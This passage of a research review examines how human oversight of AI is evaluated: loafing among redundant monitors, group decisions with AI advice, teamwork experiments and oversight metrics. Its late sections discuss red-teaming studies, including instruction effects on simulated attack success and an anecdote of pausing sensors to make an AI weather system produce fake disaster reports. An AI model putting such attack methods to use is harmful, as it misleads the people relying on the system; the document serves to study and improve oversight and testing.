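| A pair, counting diagnoses that either partner checked | 125 |
| Two people checking independently, each as often as someone working alone | 137 |
| A pair making the same number of checks as the real pairs, but with no unnecessary overlap | 144 |

People with a partner made about 25% fewer full checks than people working alone. Pairs still covered slightly more diagnoses than one person did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). With so few pairs, this result does not rule out a real benefit.

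Cymek and colleagues reasonably interpret the drop as social loafing, but the figures also suggest a coordination problem. The partners made about 169 full checks between them, more than enough to cover all 144 diagnoses. But they both checked about 44 diagnoses, and neither checked another 19. If they had agreed to take alternate diagnoses, they could have covered every one with only 72 checks each.

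A low individual count can therefore be a sign of laziness or of a sensible division of labour. To find out which, an evaluator has to look at how much the members' checks overlap and what they miss. Here the partners could not divide the work because the experimenters had forbidden them to talk, so the gaps in coverage do not show how well they would have cooperated if they had been allowed to.

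The loafing would not have shown up in questionnaires, because people with partners reported about as much motivation as people working alone and felt about as responsible for the result. But their checking declined slightly over the 48-minute session, while people working alone checked more as it went on.

### When people expect feedback

Two further studies from the same line of research tested whether expecting individual feedback keeps people from checking less when they have a partner. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when they expected feedback on their own performance. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a pair of experiments by Cymek, confirmed this by measuring how many failures people found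 as well as how often they checked. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than a single person.

The feedback was to come only after the experiment, so it can't have taught anyone to spot failures, and it didn't help the partners communicate either. Reduced effort is therefore the most likely explanation for the loss, and this is about the clearest case in which a process measure identifies what went wrong. It is still debatable whether to call the problem taskwork. People did less checking, but they did so because of how the organisation had divided responsibility, so training them to read the instruments would have been the wrong remedy.

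How much damage loafing does depends on how well people perform alone. If one person catches a share p of the errors, and two people with partners each catch 25% less than that, the pair will catch

1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

as long as their misses are independent. When p is 60%, the pair catches about 70%, so a second person is still worth having. The benefit disappears only when p reaches about 89%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the gain on easy checks, where one careful person would have been enough. On subtle AI errors that most reviewers miss, two people who are both slacking a little may still catch considerably more than one who isn't.

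Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each additional person reduces everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable than one person. For example, if one person catches 90% of errors and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%.

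### Checking one after the other

Organisations often have people check in sequence. For example, one nurse calculates a dose and another recalculates it, or two radiologists read the same mammogram. The second person may or may not see what the first one decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews studies of double reading in mammography. Some found that it detected slightly more cancers, while others found no difference or a large increase in false alarms. None measured how much effort each reader made.

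Laboratory studies suggest that a second checker's effort depends on what they know about the first. In a study of document checking, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. In another study, participants looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component. Some heard that the colleague before them was very experienced, but they could see that this person had found only 66% of the flaws. They detected as many flaws as participants who had heard nothing about their colleague's experience.

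Cymek also describes two experiments from 2022 on quality control in a simulated chemical plant. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the second couldn't see the first one's ratings, but the second inspector checked much less when the ratings were visible and nearly always right. The second inspector didn't put the time saved into the other task, which they were doing alone. Even so, pairs found more defects than single inspectors in both experiments.

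For the 2024 study, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 mammogram-like images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred except in a small window that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image people had inspected and for how long.

In one experiment, partners could not see each other's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted. These marks were always correct for the first three quarters of the task and then stopped appearing. The pair results combine the separate work of two people.

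| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Marks hidden** | | | | |
| Share of image inspected | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Targets found, out of nine per quarter | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| **Marks visible** | | | | |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
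| False alarms in the whole task | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

With the marks hidden, there was no sign of loafing, and pairs found 71% of the targets compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each independently found 40% would together find about 64%. Cymek notes that the pairs did slightly better than that. The partners exchanged nothing, so teamwork can't explain the difference. The pairs did better because people who believed they had a partner each found a few more targets than people working alone, though this difference was not significant. Two independent people with those higher rates would together find about 73%, close to the 71% the pairs found.

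When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. But they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone, so they were not loafing by the usual definition. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors came from the first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work and took longer than people working alone, although that difference narrowly missed significance.

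The second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else. They may have adopted a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms, and become reluctant to mark anything their partner had left unmarked. This reluctance helps if the partner is right, but in an oversight group it could mean that a second reviewer who receives a clean report needs unusually strong evidence to reopen it. The experiment doesn't show whether second inspectors would correct a partner's mistaken mark, since the scripted partner never made one.

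Workload may explain why second inspectors cut their effort a lot in the 2022 experiments but only a little in the 2024 ones. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Cymek considers workload a likely factor but points out that the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. If workload is the reason, a test session with a light workload will underestimate how much a busy reviewer relies on a colleague's earlier check.

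Self-reports were again of little use. With the marks visible, all three groups gave the same average answer, 5.89 out of 7, when asked whether they had put maximum effort into the search. Asking whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone worked better. Second inspectors scored 5.18 and first inspectors 6.12, a difference just short of significance.

Linda Onnasch, senior author of *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of social loafing in teams of people and robots, told Euronews (2023) that it is easy to track a person's gaze but much harder to tell whether the person is taking in what they see. Similarly, a log of pages viewed will count every page of an AI-written report as viewed even if the reviewer scrolled through without reading it properly.

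### Groups that discuss an AI system's advice

The Berlin experiments keep partners apart, so they measure individual effort well but can't measure how partners share information or settle disagreements. Experiments in which groups discuss an AI model's recommendations are closer to the work of a review committee.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared how groups and individuals used an AI model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Besides accuracy, they measured people's confidence, their reliance on the model, their understanding of it, the fairness of their decisions and their willingness to take responsibility. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in that decision than individuals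 were. Their decisions were also fairer by one standard, accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be equally accurate for different groups of defendants. Groups also gave the AI more credit for correct decisions.

Greater reliance on wrong advice is a bad sign in a group that is supposed to catch the model's errors. But reliance is measured from people's decisions, which, like Skitka's button presses, can't show whether a member doubted a wrong prediction but gave way to the others.

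In a later study, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues used a large language model to play devil's advocate in group discussions. Some versions argued against the AI model's recommendation, and others against the majority opinion. Only some versions could respond to what members wrote. The versions that challenged the recommendation showed some potential to help groups rely on the AI model when it was right and reject its recommendation when it was wrong. Members did not generally find the task much more work with a devil's advocate, and they thought better of the versions that could respond.

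A devil's advocate adds dissent, which is part of teamwork, but also helps with taskwork by supplying arguments that members may not have thought of. Its benefit therefore doesn't show that these groups had lacked dissent. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compare a devil's advocate with an instruction to the group to hear one objection before deciding. If the instruction worked as well, the members must already have had the arguments they needed.

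Recording members' private judgements before the discussion would also help. Natali and colleagues (2026) do this to study how AI advice affects group deliberation. Members first decide individually, then some groups deliberate before the AI gives its advice, while others start with the advice. The researchers look for automation bias, where the AI misleads people, and algorithmic aversion, where people reject its recommendations. An evaluator could use the individual decisions to count the cases in which a member started with the right answer but the group ended up with the AI's wrong one. Comparing the two orders could also show whether early advice discourages members from defending their own view.

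Nearly all the tasks in these experiments take seconds or minutes to check, and one person could check everything. That is less true of AI agents, which may work for hours before anyone reviews the result. Gaube and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Feigh (2026) among others, argue that opaque systems and agents that act over many steps need new forms of oversight. They also recommend giving each overseer explicit responsibilities, which neither the NASA crews nor the Berlin pairs had for their shared monitoring.

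Dividing the work matters more when nobody can check all of it. Suppose an AI agent has changed 40 files and each of two reviewers has time to read 25. If they choose files independently and at random, they will cover about 34 between them. If they divide the list first, they can cover all 40 and read ten of them twice. Each reviewer reads 25 files either way, so counting the files each one read would give both approaches the same score. A log of who opened which file would show the difference, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

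## Experiments that score the same people or teams on both dimensions

The checking experiments recorded what people did, but none measured beforehand each participant's ability to do the task and to work with others. A few experiments have measured both abilities. They can show whether measuring the ability to work with others helps predict a group's results, and whether the effects of the two abilities add up or depend on each other.

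### A simulated rescue with human and AI advisers

In *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied 113 teams of three in a search and rescue task built in the video game Minecraft. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, know or intend.) The medic treated victims, but could treat critically injured ones only if a teammate stood close by. The engineer cleared rubble, and the transporter, who moved fastest, could tell from a distance whether a room contained a victim. Teams completed two 17-minute missions, but Bendell and colleagues analysed only the second, in which the shared map blacked out.

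Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers. The AI advisers watched the players and commented on how they worked together. They could not act in the building and did not have the locations of all the victims.

Before the missions, each player took six tests. The tests of taskwork potential were questionnaires on sense of direction and video-game experience, and a timed test of basic actions in the game. The tests of teamwork potential were a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and questionnaires on sociable dominance (being assertive in company) and attitudes to working in groups. Players counted as high on a dimension if they scored above the median on at least two of its three tests. Each team's profile was the one most of its members had.

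This way of scoring a team is crude, because a team with two players just above the median gets the same label as a team of three experts. Even a single median split loses information. If a normally distributed score correlates with an outcome at 0.5, splitting it at the median reduces the correlation to about 0.4. The tests also measure potential, so they can't show how well a team cooperated.

### What the two profiles predicted

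Among individual players, medics with high taskwork potential healed more critical victims (p = 0.006), and transporters with high teamwork potential moved and evacuated more of them (p = 0.020 and 0.046). Bendell and colleagues write that teamwork potential also helped the medics, but their table shows no significant effect (p = 0.509).

The only pure measure of taskwork was how much rubble the engineer cleared, and the taskwork profile did not predict it (p = 0.425). With 107 engineers, the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for medics. The amount cleared may be a poor measure of taskwork, since a good engineer clears only the rubble that matters.

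The next table gives the results for whole teams. Each cell shows η² (the share of variation in the outcome that the effect explains) and the p-value. An interaction means that the effect of one profile depends on the other.

| Outcome | Taskwork profile | Teamwork profile | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission score | 0.043 (p = 0.037) | 0.004 (p = 0.530) | 0.058 (p = 0.015) |
| Victims treated but not evacuated | 0.000 (p = 0.879) | 0.003 (p = 0.590) | 0.050 (p = 0.029) |
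| Time lost when players got trapped | 0.003 (p = 0.562) | 0.000 (p = 0.881) | 0.089 (p = 0.003) |
| Use of markers to share information | 0.002 (p = 0.617) | 0.008 (p = 0.375) | 0.029 (p = 0.098) |

Teams high on both dimensions had the best mission scores (F(1,93) = 6.12 for the interaction). Teams with high teamwork and low taskwork potential had the worst, behind teams low on both. Adding a teamwork score to a taskwork score would have explained only about 0.4 percentage points more of the variation in mission scores. The interaction explains nearly 6 points, so a prediction that only adds the two scores can miss most of the second score's predictive value.

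Bendell and colleagues class the first two outcomes as combined measures of taskwork and teamwork, and the last two as measures of teamwork. They write that neither profile had an effect of its own on the combined measures, but their table shows a significant effect of taskwork on mission score. It is also unclear how well the profiles measure taskwork and teamwork. On its own, the teamwork profile predicted neither teamwork outcome, and the taskwork profile did not predict the rubble count. Of the four interactions, only the one for time lost would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

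Nobody knows why higher teamwork potential went with lower scores in teams that were weak at the task. Perhaps sociable players who kept getting lost spent their 17 minutes coordinating instead of evacuating people. The players talked over a voice link, but Bendell and colleagues had not yet fully analysed what they said.

The advisers' effect also depended on how the team scored on the two dimensions. Bendell and colleagues compared teams low on both with teams high on both, and found that AI advisers improved the low teams' mission scores about as much as human advisers did (F(2,48) = 4.30, p = 0.019, η² = 0.137). The high teams did best with a human adviser, and AI advisers may have made them perform worse. But the analysis covers only 54 teams, split across six combinations of team profile and adviser condition. If the profiles were spread evenly, each combination with a human adviser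 or no adviser had only three or four teams.

### Teams that thought well of themselves

The most troubling result for an evaluator is that the teams with high teamwork but low taskwork potential, which had the worst mission scores, rated their own processes the highest (p = 0.02 for the interaction). They also found their AI advisers the most reasonable. A hospital board of sociable people who know little about the AI tool they oversee might likewise score highest on a self-rating questionnaire.

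The comparison is not exact, because the analysis of self-ratings covers about 83 teams and the analysis of mission scores covers 97. A larger follow-up, *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), did not find the same pattern.

In the follow-up, teams of three disposed of simulated bombs with the help of one of two AI advisers. Each bomb needed coloured tools in a certain order, and nobody could carry all three colours, so players often had to call a teammate before the bomb exploded. The researchers used the same kind of profile but dropped the timed test. That left two measures of taskwork, so a player had to be above the median on both to count as high on taskwork. This may be why only 27% of teams had high taskwork potential.

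This time, teams high on both dimensions rated their own processes highest, and each kind of potential raised the ratings separately. The interaction was very small and not significant (η² = 0.002, p = 0.138). The benefit to weak teams did not recur either. The advisers had little effect on performance overall, and any benefit went mainly to teams high on both dimensions.

The follow-up also used mediation analysis to examine how far teams' results shaped their opinions. This method splits the effect of a profile on a rating into the part that occurs through the team's score and the remainder.

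| Effect | Total | Part through the score | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teamwork potential on rating of own process | 0.48 | 0.17 | 35% |
| Taskwork potential on rating of own process | 0.44 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Teamwork potential on trust in the adviser | 0.63 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Taskwork potential on trust in the adviser | 0.58 | 0.08 | 13% |

Teams with strong players rated their own processes higher, and two thirds of that difference was associated with their better scores. This could be a halo effect, or the members may have correctly noticed that good cooperation had earned them the score. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because the players filled in the questionnaires after the mission.

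Teams with high teamwork potential rated their processes well even when their scores were no better. They may have cooperated better in ways that the score missed, or they may just have rated themselves generously. Independent observers could have shown which explanation was right, but the analysis used only the players' own ratings. Trust in the adviser hardly depended on the score, possibly because the players did not see the adviser as part of the team.

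The follow-up has 1,095 completed missions but only 276 participants, one of whom played 131 times. The analysis treats the missions as independent, which makes the significant results look more certain than they are. Even so, a pattern that appeared in 83 teams but not in about a thousand follow-up missions is a weak reason to distrust every sociable team. The two experiments better support the conclusion that a team's opinion of its own teamwork depends on its members' traits and its results as well as on what the team did.

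### Moving people between teams

A team's result also doesn't show which member was responsible for it. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, dealt with this by randomly assigning the same people to several teams. Their method has four steps:

1. Each person does three kinds of task alone: memorising material, finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing, and completing visual patterns from an IQ test.
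2. The experimenters randomly form groups of three, which do similar tasks face to face. Each person works in up to four groups.
3. A regression predicts each group's score from its members' individual scores. The difference between the actual and the predicted score is the group's surplus.
4. A person's "team player index" is the average surplus of the groups that person joined.

Suppose Ana's first three groups beat their predictions by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, and her fourth falls short by 0.2. Her index is the average, 0.15. After the first group, nobody could tell whether the surplus came from Ana, a teammate or how those three people got on. Because her teammates change at random, their contributions tend to cancel out as she works in more groups. Four groups are still few, so Weidmann and Deming focus on how much people differ overall rather than on ranking individuals.

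Weidmann and Deming analysed 255 people in 343 groups. After adjusting for individual skill at the task, they found that someone one standard deviation better as a team player raised a group's performance by 0.129 standard deviations (p = 0.026), about 65% as much as the same difference in task skill. Without the adjustment, the effect of a better group member was 0.244. They conclude that task skill explains about half of the variance in what people contributed, but the variances are the squares of 0.129 and 0.244, so the share is about 72%.

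Good team players did slightly better on the eyes test that Bendell and colleagues also used (r = 0.156, p = 0.012), but not on the IQ test (r = 0.045). If the individual tests are noisy, the team player index could include task skill that they miss. Controlling for all three individual skills reduced the team player effect to 0.106, which was significant only at the 10% level. Adjusting for measurement error raised it to 0.159.

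In the memory task, each member memorised different material in 92% of cases, so nobody could help anyone else remember it. People still remembered more when their teammates had done well on the eyes test, by 0.092 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the teammates' average score. Weidmann and Deming think that team players may get others to try harder. That would be the opposite of the effect in the Berlin monitoring experiments, where having a partner made people check less. It would also mean that part of the benefit of good teamwork appears in an evaluator's taskwork score.

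Weidmann and Deming found no sign that social skill helped cleverer people more than others. This differs from the interaction found in the rescue missions, but Weidmann and Deming's tasks needed much less coordination.

They describe team players as people who make a team produce more than the sum of its parts. The regression doesn't quite establish that, because it compares each group with the average group in the experiment. If every group lost a fifth of its potential, the average surplus would still be zero. To measure process loss in Steiner's sense, an evaluator also needs a nominal group.

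Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since used repeated random assignment to measure what managers contribute to their teams. The same approach could estimate what a chair contributes to a review committee.

### Whether good groups are good at everything

An organisation can use puzzles to identify the groups of reviewers that will be best at finding AI errors only if the ability to work well in a group carries over from one task to another. Weidmann and Deming tested this with a code-breaking task that they had not used to calculate the index. Among 85 groups, those with a higher average index did somewhat better (0.145 standard deviations), but the result was not significant (p = 0.185). Groups with at least one very good team player did have a significant advantage (p = 0.041).

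Psychologists have argued about a stronger version of this idea since 2010, when Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a general "collective intelligence" factor. They argued that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on many others, as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-analysed the evidence in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and disputed the factor. The World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) reports Credé's view that group performance is too complex for one general factor and depends on things such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

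How groups communicate may matter too. The LSE Business Review's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes a study with four tasks, including brainstorming and negotiation. The researchers found a general factor for individual intelligence when 91 people did the tasks alone, but no equivalent for groups that worked together online. Many oversight groups also do much of their work by message.

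In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. The best-fitting model had three components, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning, and it fitted especially well for established groups. So even defenders of the collective intelligence factor now divide it, though into kinds of thinking rather than into taskwork and teamwork.

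If there is no general factor, a score from puzzles or rescue missions is weak evidence of how well an oversight group finds errors in AI output, so the evaluator has to test the group on its real work. Even if there is one, it doesn't separate taskwork from teamwork, because a group can do well on every task just by having able members. Weidmann and Deming's adjustment for individual skill is meant to remove the effect of members' ability.

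### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, make a similar separation for people who work with an AI model. Their 667 participants solved reasoning problems with and without help from GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

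P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

so someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it, and someone one unit better has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with the AI (κ). Allowing for difficulty matters because a person who used the AI only on hard questions would otherwise seem to get little out of it.

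Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. High-ability people still did best overall, but low-ability people gained the most. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI but no better alone.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) give more detail on the same experiment in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. A statistical model with two separate abilities predicted the answers better than a model with one, by about five standard errors. People also improved by 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01) on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't merely copying its answers. If that figure is in log-odds, the usual unit for this formula, someone with a 30% chance of solving such a question alone would have a 49% chance with the AI.

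Riedl and Rosas add that people who scored zero for theory of mind got no benefit from the AI, but their estimate is too imprecise to show this. It is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes a benefit nearly as large as the 0.80 above.

The gains of 29 and 23 points are relative to people working alone, and the choice of baseline matters. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In a later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the best predictor of whether AI improved people's performance was whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. A person could therefore have a high κ mainly by using an excellent AI model, which might have done better without them.

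Testing the AI alone is not enough either. In *ChatBench*, a dataset with 7,336 conversations between people and two language models, the models' accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of people who used them. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a similar result from a pilot study that used a prediction market as its benchmark. Most participants either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm what they already thought, and the second group did worse than the AI alone. A minority reasoned with it and matched or beat the market. They stood out for perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity rather than raw cognitive ability.

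The 1997 definition of taskwork includes interactions with machines, so κ is a taskwork score despite the word "collaborative", unless the AI counts as a teammate. An evaluator can use κ to identify which reviewers get the most out of an AI model, but it doesn't measure whether they would tell a colleague what they had found.

### Adapting the designs to oversight

Nobody in these experiments supervised an AI system. In the rescue and bomb-disposal missions, the AI monitored the people. Riedl and Weidmann's participants could ignore a wrong answer, but catching the model's errors was not their job, and nobody scored them on it. Someone who is good at getting useful answers from a model may know its weaknesses well or trust it too much.

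Repeated random assignment would be fairly easy to adapt. An evaluator could have each reviewer look for seeded faults alone, then rotate the reviewers through randomly chosen panels of three and record how far each panel scored above or below the prediction from its members' individual results. Those individual results would be the taskwork scores, and the average difference across a reviewer's panels would indicate what that reviewer added to a group. The panels would need to discuss the output, because a panel that only pooled its members' separate work could beat its prediction through effort and luck, with hardly any cooperation.

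The method requires many sessions. If panels catch about 60% of faults and each session has 20, a reviewer's average over four panels has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 19 sessions per reviewer, before allowing for differences between teammates. In a department with 12 reviewers, each meets two of 11 colleagues per session, so some pairs would have to repeat by the sixth session. Weidmann and Deming tried to avoid this because people who already know each other may cooperate differently. A small department could use the method to find out whether its reviewers differ much as team players, but probably not to decide which of them to promote.

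## How groups that oversee AI systems are evaluated in practice

The 2025 Dagstuhl seminar that led to Gaube and colleagues' framework also had a working group on evaluation. The group's eight members proposed metrics at four levels, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe in the seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

| Level | Proposed metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Organisation | Documentation, global success indicators, costs |
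| Overseers | Knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task; motivation, efficiency, cognitive load |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
| Support technology | Interpretability, effectiveness in detection, predictive performance |

The list in Langer and colleagues' report has no separate level for the team. This is odd, because elsewhere in the report they include collaboration between overseers among the human factors that matter and say that teams with distributed roles can carry out oversight. The list only summarises a discussion, so it may omit points the members raised. But an evaluator who followed it would measure each overseer's knowledge and workload without checking whether the overseers share information with each other.

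The working group also suggested assessing interventions by measures such as time to resolution, coverage of delegation and whether actions follow the protocol. These come closer to measuring teamwork. Time to resolution, for instance, includes the delay when a radiologist reports a fault to someone who is on leave. However, it does not distinguish two days of waiting from two days of difficult analysis, so the evaluator would need to record when each person received the case and when they started on it.

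Comparing the AI system's performance with and without oversight shows what the overseers add, but not how much of that comes from working as a group. If the system is right in 90% of cases alone and 94% with three overseers, one overseer might have achieved 94% too. The working group recommended comparative studies, for example of different interfaces. Such a study could easily include a comparison with a single overseer.

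### Two overseers in a hiring process

The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues' framework shows what an evaluator can miss without assessing the team as a whole. An AI system transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores their fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns of poor audio and high error rates. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them concern fairness.

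Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds and noticed a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers. They concluded that the case needed clearer roles and accountability. Their example shows that a plan can name the responsible people and still leave this risk in place. Everyone in it is told to report problems to the other layers, but also to use their own discretion about when to intervene. Because this was an exercise on paper, it can't show how often real overseers leave a problem to each other.

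Suppose the hiring manager sees that three applicants with strong accents have surprisingly low scores, and interviews them anyway. She assumes that the technician's dashboard will pick up the pattern. The technician sees a small dip in one group's scores, but assumes that the manager would have reported any effect on real applicants. The system goes on marking down other people, yet all four levels of metrics could look good, because the documentation is complete, both people know their jobs, the warning tool works, and the manager has improved the outcome for three applicants.

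Evaluators could count the warnings that at least one overseer saw and nobody followed up. They could also ask each overseer separately, "Who stops the system if one group's scores fall?" If each names the other, the evaluator learns that neither expects to stop the system before this harms anyone.

### Counting reviews, incidents and models

Organisations also need to decide how much oversight to pay for. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding the cheapest division of work between an AI agent and human reviewers that meets a reliability target. They choose the division using one set of cases and test it on another.

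One case study covers 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves (72.8% and 72.5%). For the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, however, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases.

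This is useful to know when buying an AI system, but the result depends on how good the reviewers are, and the method takes a model of human oversight as one of its inputs. In a simplified form, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − s) × a + s × h

where s is the share of cases that people review, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and h is the accuracy of the reviewed cases after review. Suppose people review 30% of cases and the agent is right on 80% of the rest. If the reviewers get 95% of their cases right, R is 84.5%. If they get only 75% right, because they are tired or never discuss the difficult ones, R falls to 78.5%. The share of cases under review is 30% either way. An organisation therefore has to measure h on its own reviewers, working as they normally do.

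In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, the primary measure is the number and severity of safety incidents. Serious incidents are too rare to distinguish one crew from another, but control centres already log every action controllers take and record their conversations with pilots and supervisors. An evaluator could use these recordings to score handovers and warnings.

Few published studies evaluate how well hospital AI committees deliberate. Counting the tools they handle is easier. Duke University's health system, for example, reported in 2022 that it was managing 52 predictive models under its governance framework. This figure indicates the workload, but it would be the same if one member made every decision and the rest agreed. The number of tools a committee restricts or withdraws is a little more informative, though a committee with good tools may have no reason to restrict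 any. To evaluate the discussion itself, somebody would have to record who raised each problem, what evidence the members had and whether they used it.

### What counts as success for a red team

Red teams have a more obvious outcome score, the number or share of attacks that succeed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including the red-teamers' role and how the organisers judged success.

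Red-teamers mostly wrote prompts to provoke the AI system, and some also judged its responses. Success could be a yes-or-no flag on a response or a score on a rubric with several categories of harm. Some competitions also scored people on how few turns of conversation they needed. All of these measures assess attacks, and none shows whether red-teamers helped one another.

Leaving teamwork unscored is reasonable in many cases, because there was little of it to score. Feffer and colleagues list 14 exercises in which people worked individually and five in which they worked in teams. One of the five was a medical exercise with 12 groups of three to five people. In an exercise like that, a group's total could depend on whether a doctor who noticed a strange answer told a colleague who knew how to exploit it. The scoring could also discourage such help, since at least 12 of the human exercises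 offered money, and if a prize goes to whoever submits the successful attack, people have a reason to keep half-finished ideas to themselves.

A difference in red teams' success rates may reflect their instructions rather than their skill. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the instructions and keeping the attacking AI model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The five instruction templates differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to be sure which feature mattered, and people may respond differently from an AI model. Still, it would be unwise to compare the scores of two red teams that had different instructions.

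### Pressure on red teams

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines the setting in which red teams work. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harms or worked closely with those who did. They included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The researchers recruited them online and through other participants, and sorted their answers into 266 codes and 31 categories.

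Ren and colleagues describe three obstacles, the first of which is resistance from the organisation. Red teaming often started only after the software was finished, when any serious finding meant expensive changes. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another had helped find a way to pause the sensors that supplied an AI weather forecasting system. His managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought they could use for publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop.

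The second obstacle, which Ren and colleagues call "mediocracy", is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An outside expert received a government list of four or five thousand sensitive keywords and tested whether a chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different set of keywords and met to coordinate, but they discussed only the keywords on their lists. A rater might well give this group good marks for dividing the work and keeping each other informed, even though the group would miss any harm that was not on the lists.

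The third is inertia. A participant explained that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to become less creative and look for faults that follow from the training. Close contact between the two teams then makes the testing worse, so an evaluator has to specify whose cooperation should count. Red-teamers should share attacks with one another, but it may be better for them to hear little from the developers until the attacks are over. The two teams then need to talk so that the faults can be fixed.

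Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Several of the most striking stories come from the two participants who worked for outsourcing firms, and the researchers did not measure how many faults each team found. But the stories show how hard it can be to interpret an outcome score. If a red team reports no serious faults, the system may be safe, the members may lack skill or not share what they know, or a manager may have told them to stop. Scores for taskwork and teamwork would help an evaluator check the second explanation but not the third, so the evaluator should also record when the testing began, what the team was allowed to attack and which findings it had to drop.

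Low status can also make it hard for red-teamers to convince others even when they are right, as it did for the gunners in Torrance's aircrews. In one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Red-teamers who spent their days looking at disturbing output also reported that most companies gave them no formal psychological support, so they relied on one another or endured it silently. Supporting a colleague is part of teamwork, but counting successful attacks does not measure it.

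### Overseers who want company

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what would help them. They held four workshops, each with three students or researchers in computer science or psychology who had grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

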